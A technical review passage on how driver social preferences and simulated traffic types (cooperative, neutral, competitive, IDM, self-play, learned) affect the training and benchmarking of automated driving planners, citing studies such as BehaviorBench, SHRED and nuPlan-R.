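Drivers with the right of way were close to neutral on average, while the turning drivers varied. Sometimes a driver's angle changed during the turn. In one encounter, the oncoming driver slowed to offer the gap and the turning driver accelerated to take it, which the model classed as competitive. Once the turning car had a safe lead, its driver eased off and became cooperative. Zhao and colleagues also found that two drivers were almost never strongly competitive towards each other.

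The PETs of competitive and cooperative turns did not differ significantly (p > 0.2), though this does not prove that the two were equally safe. A likely reason for the similar PETs is that drivers competed when they had time to spare. If both cars had kept their speed, the average gap would have been 3.5 seconds in competitive turns and 2.8 seconds in cooperative ones, though this difference is uncertain (p = 0.07).

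The researchers simulated turns from both kinds of start. With a gap of 2.5 seconds, a competitive turn ended in a collision and a cooperative one did not. With 3.5 seconds, neither collided, but the competitive turn used up more of the gap and did not get the driver across any sooner. Zhao and colleagues suggest that competitive drivers accelerate to make it clear that they are going first.

A fixed angle for each driver is therefore a simplification, since the same person might be competitive with a three-second lead and cooperative without one. CoPO's drivers keep one angle for the whole trip, and its outer loop chooses the angles to improve traffic success rather than to match how people drive.

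Zhao and colleagues turned their observations into a rule for an automated car. The car uses −22.5° when the other driver appears cooperative or when it has a lead of more than three seconds, and 45° otherwise. In simulated turns across endless oncoming traffic, a planner with this rule accepted more offers from yielding drivers than four other planners did. One of those planners modeled everyone as selfish and tended to stop in the middle of the intersection, where even a cooperative driver no longer had a reason to make room. The rule is based on observations at one intersection on one afternoon, so it may not hold elsewhere.

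### Explaining merges without concern for others

In *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024) offer an alternative explanation in which drivers pay attention to one another but put no weight on each other's rewards.

The data came from nine pairs of people in a driving simulator. Each pair approached a point where two lanes merged, repeating each of 11 starting conditions ten times, for a total of 990 trials. The participants could accelerate and brake but not steer. The researchers told them to keep their initial speed and avoid a collision, and gave neither car the right of way. After a collision, the simulator paused for 20 seconds, longer than a whole trial.

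In the model, a driver plans a constant acceleration that minimises the sum over the next six seconds of

(speed − desired speed)² + acceleration²

This cost function does not include the other driver's delay or comfort. It also leaves out collisions, which the model handles with a limit on risk. The driver watches the other car's position, speed and acceleration, forms a belief about where it will be, and estimates the probability of a collision. If this probability exceeds the driver's personal threshold, the driver makes a new plan that lowers it. When the risk has stayed low for 1.6 seconds, the driver returns to the desired speed.

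The two drivers in one pair had risk thresholds of 0.49 and 0.63. If both believe there is a 55% chance of a collision, the driver with the lower threshold brakes or accelerates and the other carries on. In the experiment, the driver with the lower threshold did nearly all the collision avoidance. A model based on preference angles could label that driver cooperative and the other neutral or competitive, although in the threshold model they differ only in how much risk they tolerate.

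The simulated drivers behaved much like the real ones at all three levels that the researchers examined:

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 990 trials | 28 | 29 |
| Average gap at the merge point | 4.5 m | 4.8 m |
| Effect of a head start | More likely to go first | More likely to go first |
| Effect of a higher speed | Less likely to go first | Less likely to go first, but a weaker effect |

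Like human drivers, the model also held a steady acceleration and changed it only at certain moments. It reproduced the gap less accurately in particular conditions, and one simulated driver stopped completely in 2 of 10 trials, which no human driver did.

So the model can account for these merges without any weight on the other driver's reward. This is important because a merge is where one would expect such a weight to matter. But the weight had little chance to matter in this experiment, because neither driver had much to gain at the other's expense. Nobody was in a hurry, both people had the same instructions, and they shared a strong interest in avoiding the 20-second pause.

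The model also had several ways to fit the data. The researchers estimated the thresholds from the same trials that they later compared with the simulations, and adjusted some other settings by hand. They also let the thresholds depend on each car's relative position and speed, to represent traffic customs such as the following driver's responsibility to keep a gap. That adjustment could also account for some courtesy. A fairer test would fit a preference-angle model to the same people and see which model predicts new trials better.

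### Self-interest at city intersections

*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compares neutral and cooperative drivers, but in ordinary traffic at intersections. It uses recordings of 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C. The drivers are modelled as players in a differential game, where each continuously controls its movement to minimise its own cost function. This function covers speed, lane position, smoothness, the gap to the car ahead and predicted conflicts with crossing traffic. The researchers estimated ten settings for each vehicle, including how late its driver reacts to others.

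They then compared three versions that differ only in how the drivers take account of each other. In the main version, drivers are self-interested and anticipate one another's responses. In the independent version, each driver assumes the others will not react. In the cooperative version, all drivers minimise the sum of everyone's costs, which corresponds to an angle of 45° when the social term is the sum of the others' rewards.

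To test the models, the researchers predicted each vehicle's position with settings estimated from other vehicles, and gave the model only that vehicle's route. The table shows the average position error in metres. It also includes a model that learns one reward function for all drivers, and SUMO, a widely used rule-based traffic simulator.

| Model | All 819 vehicles | 521 with another vehicle nearby | 298 without |
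|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested, anticipating | 7.45 | 7.62 | 7.16 |
| Self-interested, independent | 7.78 | 8.09 | 7.23 |
| Cooperative | 7.77 | 8.04 | 7.31 |
| Learned reward | 8.38 | 8.55 | 8.10 |
| SUMO | 11.06 | 10.68 | 11.72 |

Modelling drivers as self-interested and able to anticipate each other gave the best predictions. The cooperative version's error was 0.32 metres larger, which is statistically significant but only about 4%. Some of that gap probably has nothing to do with cooperation, since the cooperative version's error was 0.15 metres larger even for vehicles with nobody nearby. When the models were also given each vehicle's end location, the two versions did not differ significantly, and the cooperative version's average error was slightly lower.

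These results count against everyone driving at 45°. They don't rule out weaker concern for others, such as 15°, or a mixture of cooperative and competitive drivers, because every driver in a version had the same attitude. They are therefore compatible with the improvement that Schwarting and colleagues found from using individual angles.

The recordings also contained few close encounters. The median predicted distance between crossing vehicles was 9 to 13 metres, so the weight that drivers put on avoiding conflicts barely affected the fit. That weight mattered a great deal when Khakpour and colleagues simulated 93 much tighter conflicts. With the settings estimated from the recordings, 43% ended in a collision. Raising the weights on conflicts and steering cut this to 12%, and a stronger penalty for contact removed the remaining collisions. A model can therefore fit ordinary traffic well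 but simulate near misses badly.

In the new recordings, only a few pairs had one vehicle wait for another to cross. The model predicted the crossing order correctly in seven out of eight of these cases, with a median PET error of 0.25 seconds. However, it was given each vehicle's final position, which makes the order much easier to predict.

The study also supports drawing simulated drivers from real ones. The simulation reproduced 81% of the recorded spread in average speeds when each vehicle got the average settings for its type of movement, and 92% when each got the complete settings of one real driver. Averaging loses some of the variety because it removes combinations such as a driver who is both fast and patient.

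### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Instead of modelling human preferences explicitly, designers can keep self-play drivers close to recorded ones. They first train a policy to imitate people, called an anchor, and then add a penalty to self-play whenever the learner's choices differ from the anchor's. The training loss becomes

PPO loss + λ × difference between the anchor's and the learner's action probabilities

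where λ sets the strength of the pull (it has no connection with the λs in earlier sections). The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose there are two actions and the anchor brakes with a probability of 0.8. A learner that brakes with a probability of 0.1 gets a penalty of 1.36λ, and one with a probability of 0.6 gets only 0.09λ. The learner can still depart from the anchor if it gains enough reward by doing so.

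Human-regularised PPO (HR-PPO) applied this idea to driving in 2024, and SPACeR followed in 2025 with a much stronger anchor. Neither shows clearly how much the human data contributed. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that HR-PPO trained on only 200 scenes and 140 million steps because its simulator was slow. SPACeR's drivers learned from people in two ways at once, through an anchor trained on about 500,000 recorded scenes and through recorded pedestrians and cyclists replayed during training.

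Cornelisse and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment. Every driver was learning during training, and the reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The versions with and without an anchor used the same reward and 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. Training took 15 hours on one GPU.

The drivers were tested among copies of themselves and among replayed human traffic. In the replay test, collisions caused by the learned driver were counted separately, because a replayed car can hit it from behind. SMART, the imitation model in the comparison, predicts each road user's next movement much as a language model predicts the next word. All results in the table are percentages.

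| Training | Human driving used | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions in replay | Off-road in replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| SMART | 52 days | 6.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Anchoring the simulated drivers to half an hour of human driving data cut their at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data hardly helped. The remaining collisions were also milder, with 2% involving a change in velocity above 15 mph, compared with 23% without anchoring. However, the anchored drivers left the road about twice as often.

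The WOSAC realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and did not improve with more. SMART scored 0.755, although it crashed far more when driving among copies of itself, so a high realism score does not show that drivers can cope with each other.

Some of the change looks like courtesy. Cornelisse and colleagues watched videos of the drivers and report that the anchored ones followed at greater distances, avoided cutting in and yielded at intersections. Their reward was still neutral, so they had learned this from the anchor. The change may also be largely a matter of speed. Anchored drivers took 6.4 seconds on average to finish their trips, compared with 3.8 seconds for self-play drivers without an anchor. Discounting encourages learned drivers to arrive as early as they can, while people are usually content to arrive on time.

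The test couldn't show whether courtesy helped others, because replayed cars don't react to it. The test was also fairly easy. In the 200 hardest interactive scenes, the anchored drivers' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

An anchor represents an average of the recorded drivers, so in a simulation that mixes social preferences it would pull cooperative and competitive drivers towards the same behaviour. A designer could avoid this by training an anchor that takes a preference as an input, but would first have to estimate each recorded driver's preference, which is difficult for the reasons above.

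### Realism without demonstrations

SHRED, released in October 2026, gets similar realism scores without imitating any recorded trajectories. Chang and colleagues trained cars, pedestrians and cyclists together from random starting positions, with new destinations generated from the map. Each type has its own way of moving and its own reward. Cars use GIGAFLOW's reward, pedestrians lose points for walking in the road outside a crossing, and cyclists gain points for riding near the edge.

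SHRED's drivers are neutral, since even the doubled penalty for hitting a pedestrian is part of the car's own reward. As in GIGAFLOW, they are not given each other's reward weights. Unlike GIGAFLOW's policy, SHRED's has a memory, so in principle it can learn something about a neighbour by watching it.

The table shows the scores on the 2024 version of WOSAC. The last column measures how much the 32 simulated versions of a scene differ from one another.

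| Drivers | Imitates recordings | Realism | Movement | Interaction | Map | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | yes | 0.752 | 0.453 | 0.715 | 0.815 | 6.97 m |
| HR-PPO | through an anchor | 0.690 | 0.308 | 0.731 | 0.855 | 4.19 m |
| SPACeR | through an anchor | 0.717 | 0.378 | 0.754 | 0.863 | 1.41 m |
| SHRED | no | 0.721 | 0.402 | 0.778 | 0.832 | 5.38 m |
| SHRED, trained on nuPlan maps | no | 0.715 | 0.395 | 0.776 | 0.821 | 4.93 m |

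SHRED's lead of 0.004 over SPACeR is too small to mean much, but SHRED's drivers varied far more than SPACeR's from one simulation to the next. The version trained on nuPlan maps did almost as well on Waymo's roads, so SHRED did not depend on having seen similar streets. SHRED's score is not directly comparable to the 0.725 that Cornelisse and colleagues report, because their drivers also receive the recorded person's final location.

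The comparison with SPACeR doesn't isolate the effect of human demonstrations either, because the two systems also differ in their rewards, their networks and how they treat pedestrians. Four of SHRED's six authors also worked on SPACeR, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood the older method.

When Chang and colleagues gave every type of road user the same dynamics and reward in an ablation, SHRED's realism score fell from 0.721 to 0.686, slightly below HR-PPO. Cars lost the most, although the shared reward had been written for them. On the 2023 version of the test, SHRED scored 0.631, GIGAFLOW 0.619, and SHRED without the separate dynamics and rewards 0.604. Much of SHRED's realism therefore comes from its designers' knowledge of how cars, pedestrians and cyclists behave.

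Some of that knowledge came from recordings, because the researchers used 80,000 Waymo scenes to set the limits for comfortable driving and matched the sizes of road users to Waymo's data. SHRED therefore relies on human data, although it uses no demonstrations. The practical choice is between half an hour of recorded demonstrations with a simple reward and no demonstrations with a detailed reward.

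SHRED has the highest interaction score and SMART the lowest, even though SMART is the most realistic overall. A high score does not necessarily mean that a driver interacts the way people do. Real road users hardly ever collide, so a driver that avoids collisions well gains points whether or not it handles encounters in a human way. GIGAFLOW beat SHRED on distance to the nearest object in the 2023 test, despite its lower total.

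Chang and colleagues also looked for social behaviour among pedestrians. When they increased the number of pedestrians from 64 to 1,024, more of them walked in groups and in the same direction, although each was rewarded only for its own trip. A comparison with pedestrians frozen in random positions shows that crowding alone did not produce the pattern. But the pedestrians' destinations lie along the same pavements and crossings, which could also line them up, and the researchers did not compare the groups with real crowds.

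Training alongside reactive pedestrians and cyclists also made SHRED a better driver. On 80 difficult scenes from the InterPlan benchmark, it scored 67.5 out of 100, while a version trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists scored 54.2. The gap was much smaller, at 70.1 against 66.7, on 335 scenes with fewer concentrated interactions.

SHRED's drivers can learn only behavior that earns reward in the simulator. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that self-play may not produce richer right-of-way customs, which largely determine who goes first when a car reaches the end of a ramp.

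## Does mixed traffic make a better test for an automated driver?

A planner that passes its test in one kind of traffic may have learned only how that traffic behaves. An IDM car ignores a merging car until it is in front, and then brakes. A planner trained among IDM cars can learn to push into any gap it fits, because the car behind always gives way. It would score well in IDM traffic and badly among drivers who close the gap.

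Testing a planner in several kinds of traffic exposes such habits and can change which planner performs best. Mixing the different kinds of driver in one scene has added little so far.

### Do planners learn their traffic's habits?

The nuPlan benchmark lets a tester choose between replayed and IDM traffic. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, the IDM cars start at their recorded positions and speeds and then follow the centre of their lane. The benchmark always replays the recorded movements of pedestrians and cyclists, because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

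*CaRL* (2025) reports that planners trained by imitation scored 85 to 90 out of 100 in replayed traffic, the kind they had trained on, but had difficulty adapting to IDM traffic. Diffusion Planner, one of the stronger imitation planners, fell from 89.9 to 82.8. CaRL's own planner, trained by reinforcement learning, scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in IDM traffic.

Planners trained by self-play learn to depend on other vehicles' cooperation. They meet only copies of themselves, so they can learn exactly when another car will give way. Sisask and colleagues list too much of this dependence among the likely reasons their policies scored below GIGAFLOW.

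Some evidence points the other way. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested its self-play policies among replayed cars and among policies from separate training runs. Their gains persisted in both tests, so the policies had not merely learned conventions specific to one run. But the separately trained policies had the same reward and training method and differed only in their random seed, so they probably behaved alike in many ways.

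### BehaviorBench

BehaviorBench, which Distelzweig and colleagues released in 2026, is the most direct test of the claim. It runs each planner in the same scenes with eight kinds of traffic. The scenes come from the Waymo recordings in two sets, 1,000 drawn at random and the 1,000 most interactive. The researchers scored how interactive each recording was by how many paths crossed the ego vehicle's, how often the ego vehicle came within three seconds of a collision, how much it braked and steered near others, how crowded the scene was and how far away the goal was. They halved the score if the ego vehicle could reach its goal without turning or changing lanes.

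A planner scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise its score is 0.5 × lane alignment + 0.3 × keeping to the lane centre + 0.2 × comfort.

Four of the eight kinds of traffic are log replay, IDM, SMART and a plain self-play policy that trained with a simple reward for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road. The other four come from the conditioned policy mentioned earlier, whose ten reward settings the researchers fixed at three points:

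| Setting | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed above which the driver loses reward | 45 m/s | 20 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Time to collision below which it loses reward | 1 s | 3 s | 8 s |
| Weight on collisions | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weight on comfort | 0 | 0.015 | 0.033 |

The eighth kind of traffic mixes all three styles in one scene. As in GIGAFLOW, speed adds to the collision penalty, so at 10 m/s the aggressive driver loses 1.3 points for a crash and the cautious one loses 4.

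The three drivers differ only in driving style, so all are socially neutral. BehaviorBench therefore cannot test how a planner handles a driver who benefits from delaying it.

The settings mostly have the effects their names suggest. Distelzweig and colleagues changed the normal driver's settings one at a time. Halving the speed limit lowered its average speed by 2.2 m/s, and cutting the collision weight to a tenth of its original value raised its at-fault collisions from 3.7% to 4.9%. Cutting the lane alignment weight to a fiftieth had almost no effect.

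The table shows scores out of 100 on the interactive scenes. PDM is a rule-based planner that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. It generates 15 IDM paths with different target speeds and picks the best, but it cannot change lanes. The hybrid uses PDM until all 15 paths score zero, then switches to the self-play policy.

| Traffic | Self-play planner | PDM | SMART | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 59 | 29 | 34 | 74 |
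| SMART | 47 | 30 | 37 | 63 |
| Aggressive | 46 | 21 | 24 | 53 |
| IDM | 45 | 24 | 28 | 57 |
| Normal | 43 | 14 | 19 | 47 |
| Mixed | 43 | 13 | 15 | 45 |
| Cautious | 40 | 8 | 10 | 39 |
| Log replay | 37 | 21 | 38 | 52 |

The self-play planner did best in self-play traffic, with 59 points, and scored 12 to 22 points lower in all other traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it overfits to its training partners. But part of its lead comes from self-play traffic being easier for everybody. PDM and SMART never trained in it, and both scored 5 or 6 points higher there than in IDM traffic, while the self-play planner scored 14 points higher. So perhaps a third of its advantage comes from easier traffic and the rest from familiarity.

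More training did not steadily improve the planner's at-fault collision rate. Over 100 billion steps of experience, the rate stayed close to zero among planners of the same kind and about ten times higher among IDM cars. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane-keeping, gave the same pattern.

Mixing the three styles made little difference to the planners' scores. The self-play planner averaged 43.1 across separate runs with aggressive, normal and cautious traffic, and scored 42.6 in the mixture. The other planners scored 0.4 to 2.6 points lower in the mixture than their averages. In the 1,000 random scenes, every planner's score in the mixture was within 1.2 points of its average. A tester would have learned nearly as much from the three separate runs, and could also have seen which style each planner struggles with. But only a mixture can test encounters between styles, such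 as an aggressive car that swerves around a cautious one into the planner's path.

### Why is cautious traffic the hardest?

In the random scenes, every planner scored lowest in cautious traffic. In the interactive scenes, PDM, SMART and the hybrid did too, but the self-play planner scored even lower with log replay. The table shows the percentage of the self-play planner's drives that ended in each way, apparently for one of its three training runs.

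| Traffic | Reached goal | At-fault collision | Left the road | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 96.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Aggressive | 79.3 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 16.1 |
| Mixed | 73.3 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 20.4 |
| Cautious | 69.6 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 23.0 |
| Log replay | 63.7 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 14.3 |

"Other" means that the drive ended in a crash the planner did not cause or ran out of time. Running out of time is probably more common. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *CounterPlay* that a well-trained self-play policy usually fails this way, because it repeatedly gives way or gets stuck in a standoff.

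Cautious cars make timeouts more likely because they get in the way. In one of Distelzweig and colleagues' examples, a cautious car stops at the entrance to an intersection and stays there until the scene ends, while the human driver in the recording crossed at once. In another, a cautious car reverses to make room for an aggressive one. The selection favoured scenes with distant goals, and a car that keeps to 10 m/s covers 80 metres in eight seconds, so a planner stuck behind it may be unable to arrive in time. PDM, which can't overtake, reached its goal in 21% of scenes in aggressive traffic and 9% in cautious traffic.

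SMART's at-fault collisions doubled from 18% in aggressive traffic to 36% in cautious traffic. The researchers suggest that it misjudges drivers who yield. It learned from recordings of human drivers, who seldom stop for no visible reason, so it may expect a stopped car in front to start moving again.

Difficult traffic is not necessarily realistic. On the 2024 version of the WOSAC realism test, the scores in the interactive scenes were:

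| Traffic | Realism | Average distance from the recorded position |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded drivers | 0.80 | 0 m |
| SMART | 0.74 | 3.7 m |
| Normal | 0.69 | 6.0 m |
| Aggressive | 0.68 | 5.4 m |
| Cautious | 0.68 | 14.1 m |
| Mixed | 0.68 | 8.1 m |
| IDM | 0.67 | 7.4 m |
| Plain self-play | 0.64 | 6.5 m |

The three styles have nearly the same overall scores, but the cautious cars ended up much farther from where people actually drove. Their good scores for avoiding collisions offset their very poor scores for speed. The cautious traffic, which lowered the scores of most planners further than the other styles did, therefore moves least like real traffic. A planner that fails in it may have trouble getting past slow drivers, but its failure rate there is weak evidence of how often it would fail on a real road.

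### How the choice of traffic changes rankings

In BehaviorBench's random scenes, PDM beat the self-play planner 64 to 58 in IDM traffic. The self-play planner led 58 to 55 in aggressive traffic and 52 to 48 in cautious traffic. Someone who tested only in IDM traffic would have picked PDM, which did worse than the self-play planner in all three other traffic styles.

Peng and colleagues found a similar reversal when they replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with learned ones in nuPlan-R. The table shows scores on the hard set of scenes.

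| Driver | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Recorded human drive | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The two rule-based planners led in IDM traffic, and the two that learned from recordings led in learned traffic. On the random set the gap narrowed, but PDM-Closed stayed ahead of Diffusion Planner, 90.6 to 88.5.

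On the random set, the human drive scored only 76 among IDM cars and 94 among learned ones. A benchmark that gives a competent human 76 partly measures how well a driver fits in with IDM. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *When Planners Meet Reality* that IDM traffic can hide a planner's weaknesses and bias rankings.

The learned traffic is also biased. Since nuPlan-R still replays the less involved cars, the recorded human drive is almost guaranteed to fit the scene. It scores 94.0 in pure log replay, nearly the same as its 94.3 in nuPlan-R. Diffusion Planner and PlanTF learned from recorded driving, as the traffic model did, so they may drive like it, just as rule-based planners drive like IDM. The reversal shows that the ranking depends on the traffic, but not which ranking would hold on a real road.

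The choice of scenes matters as well as the choice of traffic, because reactive traffic makes little difference where drivers don't have to react to each other. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tested a planner that anticipates how other drivers will respond to it, in traffic made up of cars controlled by SMART. The planner's lead over the next-best planner was modest on nuPlan's hard set and nearly 30% on a strongly interactive set.

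### Does training in varied traffic help?

If planners pick up the habits of the traffic they train in, training them among more varied drivers should make them more robust. The results so far are mixed, partly because the usual benchmarks would hardly show the benefit.

Wang and the rest of the DriveZero team at Xiaomi trained a driver in nuPlan scenes among IDM cars and replayed cars. They also trained versions by self-play, in which the policy also controlled up to ten surrounding vehicles. Averaged over six nuPlan tests, the best self-play version scored 93.11 and the one trained without self-play scored 93.01. Three other self-play versions, with extra disturbances or data augmentation, scored between 92.2 and 92.4.

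The team attributes the small benefit to the benchmark, which doesn't reward more natural interaction because its background cars follow IDM. This is plausible, and the other half of the tests use log replay, where the cars don't respond to anything. But the comparison can't confirm it, because the self-play versions trained in a quarter as many simulated worlds at a time and for twice as many updates, and the team reported the best checkpoint of each run. Testing both drivers among learned traffic would have been more informative.

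The team nevertheless used self-play to train the version that drives its real cars, because rule-based and replayed traffic doesn't respond to a vehicle as real drivers do. They demonstrated this version on a crowded city road but published no comparison with one trained without self-play.

*Investigation of different social agents in reinforcement learning for autonomous driving training* (Tian, 2023), a University of British Columbia thesis, compares training traffic more directly. Tian trained drivers in the SMARTS simulator with three kinds of background car: those of the rule-based simulator SUMO, a set called ZOO that comes with SMARTS, and DRIVE, a traffic model from the company Inverted AI. Across six tasks on five maps, the drivers trained among DRIVE cars were the most consistent in completing their trips, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Tian takes this as a sign that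 DRIVE's cars are more diverse and interact more meaningfully. The evidence is indirect, because the three kinds of traffic differ in many ways, any of which could explain the result.

The strongest result for varied training comes from *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026). Its simulator fills each real-world map with a random mix of rule-based road users, including parked cars, clusters of crashed vehicles, construction zones and jaywalking pedestrians. The learning drivers get random reward weights, sizes and dynamics, and a technique called population play ensures that they don't meet only copies of themselves. A single policy trained this way ranks first on both val14, a routine nuPlan test, and InterPlan, a set of hand-made difficult scenes, which is unusual. PDM, for example, scores 92 on val14 and 42 on InterPlan, because it can follow a lane safely but can't negotiate. However,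 TerraZero changed much more than the mix of road users, so its results don't isolate the effect of variety.

### Finding failures, ranking planners and estimating risk

How much the mixture matters depends on what the test is for. Suppose a planner fails in 0.1% of its encounters with cooperative drivers, 0.2% with neutral drivers and 2% with competitive drivers. With the 50–35–15 mixture from the earlier example, its overall failure rate is

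0.50 × 0.1% + 0.35 × 0.2% + 0.15 × 2% = 0.42%

The planner's failure rate is 0.77% when cooperative, neutral and competitive drivers are present in equal shares. The same planner was tested in the first mixture, where competitive drivers make up 15% of traffic and account for 71% of its failures.

A tester doesn't need realistic shares of each driver type to find failures. Competitive drivers produce failures 20 times as often as cooperative ones, so a test with only competitive drivers finds failures fastest. Some variety is still worthwhile, because that test would miss failures that only other drivers cause, such as a standoff between two very polite cars. In BehaviorBench, the failures were mostly collisions under log replay and mostly timeouts in cautious traffic.

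To estimate real risk, the tester needs to know what share of drivers has each social preference, and nobody does. In the two psychological tests described earlier, 2.7% and 13.7% of people were competitive. If the remaining drivers keep the same 50 to 35 proportion, the planner's failure rate is 0.19% with the first share and 0.40% with the second, so the choice of test alone about doubles the estimated risk.

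The shares of cooperative, neutral and competitive drivers affect how planners rank only when the planners have different weaknesses. For example, a second, more timid planner might fail in 0.3% of encounters with cooperative or neutral drivers and 0.8% of those with competitive ones.

| Competitive share | First planner | Timid planner |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | **0.19%** | 0.31% |
| 13.7% | 0.40% | **0.37%** |
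| 33.3% | 0.77% | **0.47%** |

The last row has equal shares of all three types. The planners' ranking changes at a competitive share of about 12%, which lies between the results of the two psychological tests. A tester who reports a single score for each planner has chosen the shares without saying so. Reporting a failure rate for each type of driver avoids this problem, because readers can then apply whatever shares they believe are right.

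The traffic in the test therefore doesn't have to match the traffic on the road. The tester can run any mixture, measure the failure rate for each type of driver and then weight each rate by that type's share of real traffic. In the first example, the most precise estimate of the 0.42% failure rate comes from a test with 40% of encounters with competitive drivers and 30% with each of the other types. This split needs about a third fewer encounters than a test in the real proportions for the same precision, because most encounters in a realistic mixture are with drivers who hardly ever cause a failure.

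The weighting works only if the failure rate for each type stays the same when the mixture changes. This may not hold in a crowded scene, where a cooperative driver who has just been cut off by a competitive one may brake harder than usual. The weighting also requires simulated drivers of each type to behave like real ones. If a simulated competitive driver blocks twice as often as a real one, using the correct share of each type will not fix the estimate.

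### When is a failure the planner's fault?

BehaviorBench counts only collisions that the planner caused, and it decides this by simple rules, based on those of nuPlan:

| What happened | At fault? |
|---|---|
| The planner's car was standing still | No |
| The planner hit a stationary vehicle | Yes |
| The planner closed in on a vehicle ahead | Yes |
| Another vehicle hit it from behind or from the side | Only if the planner was changing lanes |
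| The planner's moving car touched a pedestrian or cyclist | Yes |

These rules assign fault by who drove into whom, not by whether anyone could have prevented the crash. Suppose a planner is driving at 20 m/s when a car doing 10 m/s cuts in five metres ahead. If the planner brakes at 8 m/s², the gap shrinks by 6.25 metres before the speeds match, so it crashes even if it reacts instantly. The planner is still at fault under the rules, because it closed in on a vehicle ahead. A planner that brakes hard for no reason and gets hit from behind is not at fault. And since pedestrians and cyclists in BehaviorBench replay their recorded movements, one of them can run into the planner's car, and the collision can count against the planner.

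Timeouts are even harder to judge. When a planner fails to get past a car that never moves, it may have been too timid, or there may have been no way around. BehaviorBench scores both cases as zero. It also has no traffic lights or stop signs yet, so it can't test whether a planner waits for them when it should.

A better way to assign blame for a failure is to check whether a different driver would have succeeded. Xiao and colleagues do this for crashes with a reference driver, but the attacker in their replay doesn't react to it. Wei and colleagues' method lets the other cars react, although they use it to improve a planner rather than to assign blame.

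The simulator saves its state at regular intervals. When a drive fails, the method looks back through the policy's estimates of its future reward for a point where success still seemed likely. For example, if the estimate peaked at 0.9 and had fallen to 0.1 by the time of the failure, the method might restart from the last saved moment when it was at least 0.7. It then retries the drive from there in five styles, from cautious to aggressive. The other cars keep their own styles and still react to what happens. Every retry uses the same random numbers, so differences between the outcomes come mainly from the driving style.

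A retry counts only if the car reaches its goal without a crash and no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road, except those that did so at least as early under the original style. The method then repeats the successful retry with new random numbers to reduce the chance that it succeeded by luck.

Wei and colleagues trained their policy to imitate the successful retries, using 1% as much experience as the original self-play training. It then achieved the best scores so far in all eight kinds of BehaviorBench traffic. The policy had never trained among IDM, SMART or replayed cars, so its improvement among them suggests that one weakness, yielding for too long, had lowered its scores in very different kinds of traffic.

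A successful retry is strong evidence that the failure was avoidable, because the same network succeeded from the same position. If all five styles fail, the failure may still have been avoidable, since a better driver might have found a way through or never got into that position.

Which failures should count also depends on the purpose of the test. Every planner scores zero on a scene that begins with a collision, so such scenes can't help rank planners. They made up 42% of the scenes in which the GIGAFLOW policy crashed in Waymax. An estimate of real risk should include the unavoidable crashes that would happen on real roads, because they injure people too, but leave out those that only a simulator produces.
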